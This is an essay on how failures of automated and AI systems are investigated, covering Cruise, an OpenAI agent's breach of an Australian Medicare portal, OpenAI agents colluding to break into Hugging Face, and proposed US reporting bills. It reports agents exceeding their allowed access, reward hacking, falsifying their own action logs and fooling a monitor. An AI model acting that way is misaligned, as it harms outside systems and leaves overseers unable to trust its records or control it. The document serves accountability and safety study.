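Cruise's penalties add up to about $2.1 million, and none of them punished the company for hitting or dragging a woman. Incomplete disclosure is much easier to prove than a design defect, because an official can compare the report with the video. Cruise admitted filing a false report, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the company met their conditions.

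The fines were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits was a far greater penalty. Cruise stopped its driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Other companies could reasonably conclude from the penalties that they should show regulators the whole video, but they would learn much less about how a car should behave after hitting someone.

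### The Medicare portal

Australia's 2026 inquiry began with a disadvantage that Holmes had not faced, since the evidence belonged to a private company in another country. OpenAI had set one of its unreleased agents to research medical spending. After failing to get data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time:

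| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
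| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which is consistent with the difference in time zones.

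OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The company published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed the breach.

Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the government knew about the Medicare breach. The committee's mandate ranged from national security to living standards, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a summary by the law firm Clayton Utz. Although the committee was not designed to investigate a single incident, the breach soon dominated its work.

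Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon people and documents, and parliament can punish anyone who refuses, but they cannot enforce a summons against someone in San Francisco. The committee could have summoned OpenAI's employees in Australia, but they might have known little about the agent's training. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had decided in September to skip a Senate hearing on AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman also declined to appear before the joint committee on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, instead.

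Kwon apologized. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had learned that it was better to report early with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) adds that he agreed the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents.

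These admissions were useful but voluntary. Australian law also prevents courts from using a witness's testimony to parliament as evidence against that witness, so Kwon could speak more freely there than in a courtroom. That protection does not cover the apology on OpenAI's website. The committee heard the company's explanation of what the agent had done, but could not independently test it against the full logs and the model.

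Six days after the hearing, the committee sent Albanese early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that security agencies get early access to new models before companies could train them in Australia, and that parliament keep a permanent inquiry into AI.

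A separate review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) focused on the government's response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* named Services Australia as a partner, so the agency that had missed the email for a day and a half helped to review the government's handling of it. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed for an incident like this one.

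On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It at first withheld the full text, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, but PM&C has since published it. Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages became public on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They supplied much of the detail in the timeline, including the nine-day delay inside the government, which Kwon could not have explained.

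The Australian government plans to legislate in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that could penalize companies for reporting incidents late or refusing independent checks of their models. Another proposal would make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

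### What compulsion added

| Case | Facts that came out under legal or regulatory pressure | Wait for the public | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal warnings from 2014 and 2018 | About 8 years from the pilot to the report | Findings of misconduct; a second compensation settlement |
| Horizon | Bugs, remote access and internal warnings | About 20 years to the main judgment, 25 to the first volume | Quashed convictions; compensation; a criminal investigation |
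| Dutch benefits | The 2017 memo | About 7 years from the model's introduction to the first report | Government resignation; compensation; regulatory fines |
| Cruise | The full video, after regulators pressed for it | About 3 weeks | Lost permits; three penalties for incomplete disclosure |
| Medicare portal | Government emails, but no comparable release from OpenAI | About 3 months | An apology and planned legislation |

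In the first three cases, the power to compel evidence mattered most for establishing what people knew. Victims could already show that a debt was false or that their accounts made no sense, but not that a lawyer had warned the department, because only the department had the legal advice.

The power to compel evidence doesn't help if nobody knows there is something to investigate. No committee would have demanded the logs of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had kept quiet about it. Having many victims didn't solve this problem in Britain, where subpostmasters spent years believing they were the only ones with a shortfall because the Post Office had told many of them so.

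The long waits also had less to do with the software than with who controlled the evidence. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to check on paper, and critics had explained the error by early 2017, but the government kept using the method for almost three more years. An investigator of a modern AI model would have to overcome the same institutional resistance and then work out why the model acted as it did.

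The Australian, British and Dutch governments were largely investigating themselves or a company they owned. Once ministers wanted an inquiry, they could order officials to cooperate. Australia has no such authority over OpenAI, but California shows that a regulator can get facts quickly from a private company that needs its permission to operate. OpenAI needs no license to offer ChatGPT in Australia. The committee proposed letting companies train models in Australia only if security agencies get early access. This would give the government some of that leverage, though a company could avoid the condition by training elsewhere.

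## Can an investigation be independent when the company holds the evidence?

The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in in July and August 2026 had no legal power over OpenAI and could investigate only because the company invited them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of the record of their actions.

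Unlike the NTSB, the three investigators could not subpoena evidence or decide for themselves what to publish. Their report is therefore a good test of how much an investigator can establish when the company sets the terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time. They took no fee, which is METR's standard policy, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

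OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. That was reasonable, since the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, but it was also the question most likely to move some of the blame away from OpenAI's model.

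The investigation's scope also excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes either.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had to request data and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model that powered about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

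OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI let them publish 30 verbatim, and they paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. That statement is useful, but it covers only evidence they had seen. Guatemala's truth commission could have said the same about the files it received while knowing nothing about the police archive.

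### Missing and falsified records

For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript each one came from. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. If the investigators had stopped after the two days in the original plan, they would have based their account on those transcripts alone.

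OpenAI had at first said that a fuller set would take too long to assemble, but it produced one for the third visit. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set. If the set had included the senders of only 90 percent of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. The record is therefore close to complete for the agents' main channel. But the check cannot detect messages that agents sent by other routes, or deleted before OpenAI copied the channel on 20 July. By then agents had taken administrator control of the system that stored the channel. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered much, but could not rule it out.

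They also found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, in which an agent had falsified the log to show a different action from the one it had taken. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but a more skillful falsification would be harder to spot. An earlier search for deception had missed the problem, and they learned of it only on the third visit.

Unlike an aircraft, which does not rewrite its flight recorder, an AI agent may be able to change its own logs. Anyone who relies on those logs has to ask whether it could have done so, and should put much more trust in logs the agent could not reach. METR argued in October, according to its *Updates*, that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as critical to security.

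### AI agents as analysts

The investigators could not have read all this themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A transcript of two million tokens has roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 100 hours. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person 65 working years.

The investigators handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues call such agents "often-unreliable" and expect that they missed other errors.

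The investigators also worried that the analysts were too sympathetic to the agents. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the same episode suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

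This matters for their best-known disagreement with OpenAI, over what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The investigators sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted information on the automated scorer, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Most showed an interest in both, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. Their conclusion is still plausible, because the agents had already found how to produce the answers to their tasks. But the percentages are much less certain than the finding that the attack happened.

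Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested an AI monitor on the case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation and raised no alarm. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw the results of the first copy's actions one at a time, without the earlier reasoning. An investigator could therefore have AI analysts judge an agent's actions before they read its explanations. Using another company's model would also help, as would planting falsified passages to measure how many the analysts miss.

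### Two reports on one break-in

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators' report. OpenAI's report drew on the investigators' work, but they had not seen it in advance and could not check its claims. It was 37 pages long, and the investigators' report was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

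| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | What neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the attack | Escapes and warnings from May onward | A brief account from 26 June | Why staff let the tests continue |
| The agents' conduct | A technical account of the intrusion | Their reasoning and cooperation in detail | Whether they would have done something worse |
| Their instructions | No exact prompt | A general description | The exact wording |
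| Causes in training | Persistence and reward hacking | Out of scope | Which parts of the training produced the behavior |
| The attack on OpenAI's own systems | Agents gained administrator control | Out of scope | Whether outsiders would confirm OpenAI's account |
| Planned fixes | A plan of action | Out of scope | Whether the fixes will work |

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct come from OpenAI itself. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity tests. On-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Four days later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible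 for handling incidents had not understood in early July that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

A plaintiff would want to know why the staff judged these warnings as they did. When OpenAI published, it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and the outside investigators were not allowed to look into it.

OpenAI's timeline helps clarify who discovered the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents' activity, but OpenAI linked this activity to Hugging Face only the next day, after finding stolen credentials and exchanging information with Hugging Face. If the timeline is accurate, OpenAI noticed the activity itself, but the attorneys general were also right that it recognized its role only after Hugging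 Face had detected the intrusion.

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, which may let OpenAI claim legal privilege over the work. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one from Hugging Face, the victim. Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems, so readers can check more of its account than of the account from OpenAI, the company responsible.

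OpenAI says it trained the main model when agents already had an improvised message board and unintended internet access. This may have caused the failure, because the model may have learned in training to work with other agents and get around its limits. Testing that explanation would require the training records and a copy of the model, and the outside investigators had neither.

### The next invitation

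In a footnote that bears on their independence as investigators, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents, and that this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and handling redactions. They say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

An investigator can refuse to change a finding and still place it less prominently, choose a milder word or give up an argument over a redaction. OpenAI's comments led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. The footnote does not identify the choices it refers to, so readers cannot tell which passages would have been sharper, or how much of the praise for OpenAI was meant to encourage other companies.

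The investigators gave up part of the record in exchange for future disclosure. South Africa made a similar trade by law, under conditions that anyone could read and a court could review. Here, three people made the trade sentence by sentence, while the company they were investigating commented on their drafts. They at least gave readers a reason to be careful by admitting the trade, which many investigators who depend on access probably never do.

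METR needs access from AI companies, but it does not need OpenAI's money, since it says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. OpenAI did not cut off METR's access after the August report. In October METR published the results of a test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, so one of the safeguards OpenAI is relying on has now had some outside scrutiny. But OpenAI may have stayed cooperative because the August report was fairly gentle, so this is poor evidence that METR would have kept its access after a harsher one.

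The investigators thought the investigation set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had let them investigate while its own inquiry was still running, answered their questions and kept supplying data they requested. Critics, including Redwood's own chief executive, replied that the most important parts were out of scope. They asked why no outsider had examined the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, or what happened in May. Some would not call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite anyone next time.

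The outside investigators have the better argument if the alternative was a report from OpenAI alone. Without them, the public would have known much less about how the agents reasoned, and nobody outside the company would have tested whether the transcripts were complete. But a developer that allows outsiders only two days and a list of agreed questions can now cite OpenAI's initial terms as a precedent. OpenAI had sole discretion over whether to grant the extra four days, during which the investigators obtained the nearly complete set of transcripts and discovered the falsified logs.

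### What a root-cause investigation would need

On 28 July, a day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR called for a much deeper kind of investigation for the worst incidents. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. METR wanted outside researchers to run the models, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they would also test how a model behaves when its developer leaves out parts of its training data. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could provide basic facts sooner. The August report came from a narrower inquiry of this kind.

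Anthropic agreed to broader terms in September. METR would investigate the cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. It would have access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

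The agreement made the record more complete before METR had published anything. While collecting transcripts for the investigators, Anthropic's staff found a set that their first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. That result is reassuring, though it depended on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the behavior of others.

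Anthropic's staff could also rerun the models, which the outsiders at OpenAI could not do. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it was given. Clearer evidence that the target was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. These experiments helped overturn Anthropic's July explanation that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The company conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Even with full access, Anthropic found no single root cause.

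The first eight weeks would have ended in early November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the Anthropic incidents. It also omitted the August investigation of OpenAI, so the missing entry is weak evidence that no report exists.

### More access, more redactions

In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should, among other things, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and the company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They might not depend on Anthropic for money, but they could hardly do this work if the company withdrew their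 access.

Two METR publications from that autumn suggest that deeper access can make it harder to publish the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let them share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential details because they might help its rivals develop AI faster.

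Two cases do not prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more that the company will want to redact. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know they are taking METR's word for a lot. They still cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

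One of the August investigators had already warned against this kind of reliance. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk, so they need to see the evidence and argue about it. When an aircraft investigator reports a missing bolt, other engineers know what that implies. If an AI investigator reports that a model is probably safe but withholds the reasons, other researchers have little to examine.

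Companies have good reason to keep some evidence secret, because a rival or a criminal could misuse it. A second team could still examine the same confidential material without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the two teams had different funders and different critics but reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have more reason to believe it, even if the company kept the logs private. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

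## How could one failure be investigated for all three aims?

A second team of evaluators would still need the company's permission to see the evidence, unless a law gave the team a right to see it. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would give the government more power over evidence of AI failures, but none would create a complete system for establishing the facts, deciding liability and protecting people who speak up. An earlier attempt to create an equivalent of the NTSB for computer break-ins helps show what such a system would need.

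### A review board without subpoenas

President Biden ordered a Cyber Safety Review Board modeled on the NTSB in 2021, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. About 15 people from federal agencies and private companies served on it part-time, and a Homeland Security official chaired it. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

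In its best-known report, from April 2024, the board described how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior American officials' email. It found that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and called the company's security culture inadequate. An investigator without subpoena power can therefore criticize a company bluntly, at least when the company cooperates and the government is an important customer.

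The board also got Microsoft to correct its account. In September 2023 the company had published a blog post with a theory of how the hackers obtained the key. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, ending their unfinished investigation into Chinese hacking of American phone companies. Biden had created the board by executive order, so his successor could stop its work without Congress. A statute would protect a new board better, but not completely. In May 2025 President Trump removed a member of the NTSB, even though Congress had established that board by statute.

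### The bills of 2026

Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a similar board with more power. Its five members would serve five-year terms and could subpoena witnesses, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). They would investigate near misses as well as completed attacks, without assigning fault. But the board would review only hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it might have had no authority over the break-in at Hugging Face. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

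Four other bills deal mainly with reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June, and two Democrats joined him in August, according to PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with five cosponsors, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in sponsoring the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

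| Bill | Deadline for reporting | Near misses | Use of the report | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent | Only if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm | Not as evidence against the developer, except to enforce the act | The Commerce Department can subpoena evidence to enforce the act |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt | State attorneys general can choose to receive reports; the reporting section has no use limit | The department can order an outside assessment of the largest developers |
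| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Loss of control counts, but not during structured testing | Exempt from public-records laws | The Homeland Security Department can subpoena evidence |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | None, because reporting is voluntary | Events that materially raise a risk count | Anonymized entries in a public database | NIST identifies causes but has no new power to compel evidence |

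Warner's bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but its job would be to develop tests and best practices, not to investigate failures.

None of these bills has become law, and any not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

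The FRONTIER Act could also weaken reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Act would override state incident-reporting laws, including California's. If a court then struck down the federal reporting rules but left the override in place, companies might not have to report to anyone.

### One investigator or two

A single body would cost less, need fewer of the scarce people who understand these models, and spare witnesses from telling their story twice. But people are unlikely to speak freely to an investigator who can also punish them, which is why NASA, rather than the FAA, collects pilots' confidential reports.

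Two bodies investigating the same events can also interfere with each other. In 1987, during its investigation of secret arms sales to Iran, Congress compelled Oliver North, a former White House aide, to testify on television. In return, prosecutors could not use his testimony, or evidence derived from it, against him. They sealed the evidence they already had to prove that it did not come from his testimony, and a jury convicted North in 1989. An appeals court set the convictions aside the following year because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial.

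Separate bodies for safety and liability therefore seem better for AI, but only if they agree on an order of work. Both should receive the logs at the start. The safety investigators should then take statements in private and leave those statements out of their early publications.

### Compelling evidence without frightening witnesses

Companies might respond to subpoenas by sending lawyers instead of engineers. Microsoft cooperated with the board's review without a subpoena, but the board depended on the company's goodwill, and the outsiders who investigated OpenAI depended on OpenAI's. A sensible compromise would be to compel companies to hand over logs, documents and access to models, and to offer protection to employees who explain them.

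Of the four, Moran's reporting bill has the clearest limit on how reports can be used. Nobody could use a company's report, or material the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence against that company, and plaintiffs could not demand either through discovery. The company would still be liable if someone could prove the case from information obtained independently, so logs that existed before the report would remain available to a plaintiff.

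The bill restricts governments more than private plaintiffs. Governments could not use any information in the report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting law itself. If a company attached its logs to the report, a state attorney general might have to prove that the state got its copy from another source. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that attaching a log to a report does not protect the log.

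On its face, the use limit also protects the wrong party, because it covers proceedings against the developer that submitted the report but does not mention the developer's employees. The evidence from air traffic control supports protecting individuals more than it supports protecting companies. A better rule would keep an engineer's statement to safety investigators from being used as evidence against her, and bar her employer from firing her for making it. It would not protect her employer's emails, test results or logs.

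### Keeping the logs and the model

According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he and Moran want companies to preserve forensic records so that people can learn from failures. Their Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and its telemetry, the data the system records about its own operation. But this requirement would apply only after the Homeland Security secretary had found that an incident occurred and issued an order.

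That could be too late. Suppose a company deletes logs after 30 days and notices a failure on day 20. It could meet the bill's deadline by reporting on day 35, but by then the logs from the first five days would be gone. The company might have kept them under the ordinary duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, but only if it expected someone to sue.

An automatic duty to preserve evidence would be safer. As soon as a company suspected a serious failure, it would have to stop deleting the relevant logs and keep a working copy of the model with its settings and tools. It would also have to keep the previous version, so that investigators could test whether an update caused the problem.

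Stored logs may expose private conversations, and a thief could steal a stored copy of a dangerous model. Encrypting both and keeping them only for a fixed period would reduce these risks, but Congress would have to decide who could decrypt the model.

### Making silence expensive

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could pay up to $2 million a day for most violations, including failing to report an incident, but up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order or violating the accompanying duty to preserve evidence. The government would also have to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily. These rules would give a company a reason to admit a failure and keep the evidence, even if it had already missed a deadline.

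Moran's reporting bill also sets a maximum fine of $2 million a day. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government after finding the Medicare breach. If it had taken as long to tell the Commerce Department under this bill, it would have missed the seven-day deadline by at least 22 days and faced a fine of up to $44 million.

Daily fines give companies more reason to disclose failures that outsiders are unlikely to discover, because the possible penalty keeps growing. In the earlier model of disclosure, a company with a 5 percent chance of discovery had reason to stay silent unless the penalty exceeded $1.9 billion. A fine of $2 million a day would take 950 days to reach that amount. Few officials would impose the maximum for that long, so the government would still need ways to find hidden failures.

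A company could also avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents, as it could under California's law. Congress could require developers to search their test transcripts regularly, as Anthropic did voluntarily in July, and to report what they searched for even when they found nothing.

### Which failures to investigate

A high threshold lets investigators focus on the worst cases, but it also excludes events that could have warned them. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model's unintended behavior counts only if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A loss of control has no such minimum, but it must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). That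 break-in began as a structured test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it wouldn't count as a loss of control. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached the internet.

The near-miss rule in Moran's reporting bill has a different gap. A company would have to report an event if only luck or someone outside the company had prevented serious harm, but not if its own safeguards had. This would spare officials many reports about safeguards that worked, but they might not learn that a company had begun relying on its last safeguard every week to prevent serious harm.

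The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting hub that would also accept *hazards*, situations that are likely to cause harm but have not yet done so. The hub would need a way to sort minor reports from urgent ones. Congress could set a low threshold for a short report and a much higher one for a full investigation. Officials could then investigate a minor event if similar reports kept arriving.

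### When to publish, and what to tell victims

Early publication lets other companies fix the same fault, but early explanations are often wrong. Microsoft had to withdraw its theory about the stolen key, and Anthropic changed its account of why Claude had attacked real systems. Investigators should therefore publish urgent warnings and confirmed facts first, and wait to assign causes. Moran's bill would let companies send the government incomplete first reports and update them as they learn more. That should make a delay like OpenAI's in Australia harder to justify.

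The public would get much less. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would send Congress and the president a yearly summary with company names removed, starting by January 2028. After an incident, it could also order a licensed outside organization to assess one of the largest developers. The assessors could see unredacted records and would have to describe any limits on their access, and the department could review disputed redactions. This would be much better than an investigation by invitation, but the assessors would judge whether the company manages catastrophic risk adequately, not establish what happened to a particular victim.

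The reporting rules in these four bills don't give victims a right to learn that an AI system harmed them. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents in confidence. Officials would have to review companies' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. Under Warner's bill, NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident but would need to ask the people affected only if it wanted to name them.

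Safety investigators have reason to keep victims' lawyers out of technical meetings, because engineers need to speak freely there. They could still tell victims what happened to them, take their questions at the start and answer those questions before the report comes out. Victims may also have their own evidence, as the families in the chatbot cases did.

### A hospital's scheduling agent

Imagine that a hospital uses an AI agent to read referrals and book appointments. On 1 March the vendor updates the model, and the agent starts treating some urgent referrals as routine. Over ten weeks it delays 40 urgent appointments by an average of six weeks. One of the patients, Ana Reyes, has a tumor that doctors find late.

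In the third week, a booking clerk emails her manager about the delays, but he blames a staff shortage. Before the release, an engineer at the vendor had seen the new version do worse on one test and dismissed the result as chance. Sixty other hospitals use the same update.

Under liability alone, Reyes first has to suspect that something other than a busy hospital caused her delay. If she sues, her lawyer can obtain the clerk's email and the engineer's test result. The hospital and the vendor may also blame each other, which could bring out more evidence. But their lawyers will probably tell both employees to say as little as possible. If the companies settle, the other 39 patients and 60 hospitals may never hear about the fault.

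If the only investigation is a no-blame one, investigators interview the clerk, the manager and the engineer within two weeks. The engineer explains that the test often gave false alarms, so the investigators recommend a better test and warn the other hospitals. Under a strict version of this design, neither the report nor any evidence they collect may be used in court. Reyes can find out why she waited, but would have to prove it in court from other sources.

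The investigation runs on two tracks that share raw data. The hospital and vendor must preserve the logs, the referrals, the test results and both versions of the model, and a custodian independent of both keeps a copy. Safety investigators interview the staff under a rule that limits how the interviews can be used, while the hospital tells all 40 patients what happened. Reyes's lawyer can use the raw data, with other patients' details removed, but not the interviews.

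Reyes's expert runs the referral through each version of the agent 100 times, because the agent does not always give the same answer. The old version marks it urgent 96 times and the new version 11 times. Without the update, Reyes would very probably have received an urgent appointment, which is enough to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the update caused the delay. She still needs a doctor to show that the delay made her illness worse. If her claim requires proof of carelessness, she also needs evidence that the hospital or vendor should have acted differently.

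The times in this table are rough guesses:

| | Liability only | No-blame only | Two tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Staff under oath, after about 18 months, unless the case settles first | Staff in private, within two weeks | Staff in private, within two weeks; under oath later if Reyes sues |
| What the public sees | Her complaint, and perhaps nothing more after a settlement | A warning within a month and a report without names after nine months | The same warning and report, plus anonymized data after three months |
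| What Reyes can prove | The cause of the delay and the missed warnings, if discovery goes well | From the investigators' evidence, nothing in court | The cause of the delay from the shared data; the missed warnings from emails and test results |
| When she can prove it | Two or three years after the failure, if she learns of it | Never with that evidence | About four months for the cause; a year or more for carelessness |

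The two-track design gives the engineer less protection than she might want. A lawyer can find the test result and ask her under oath why she ignored it, even without seeing what she told the safety investigators. But the company can't hide the result by keeping her quiet, so she loses less by explaining it. She may still leave out her private reasons, such as pressure from a manager to meet a deadline.

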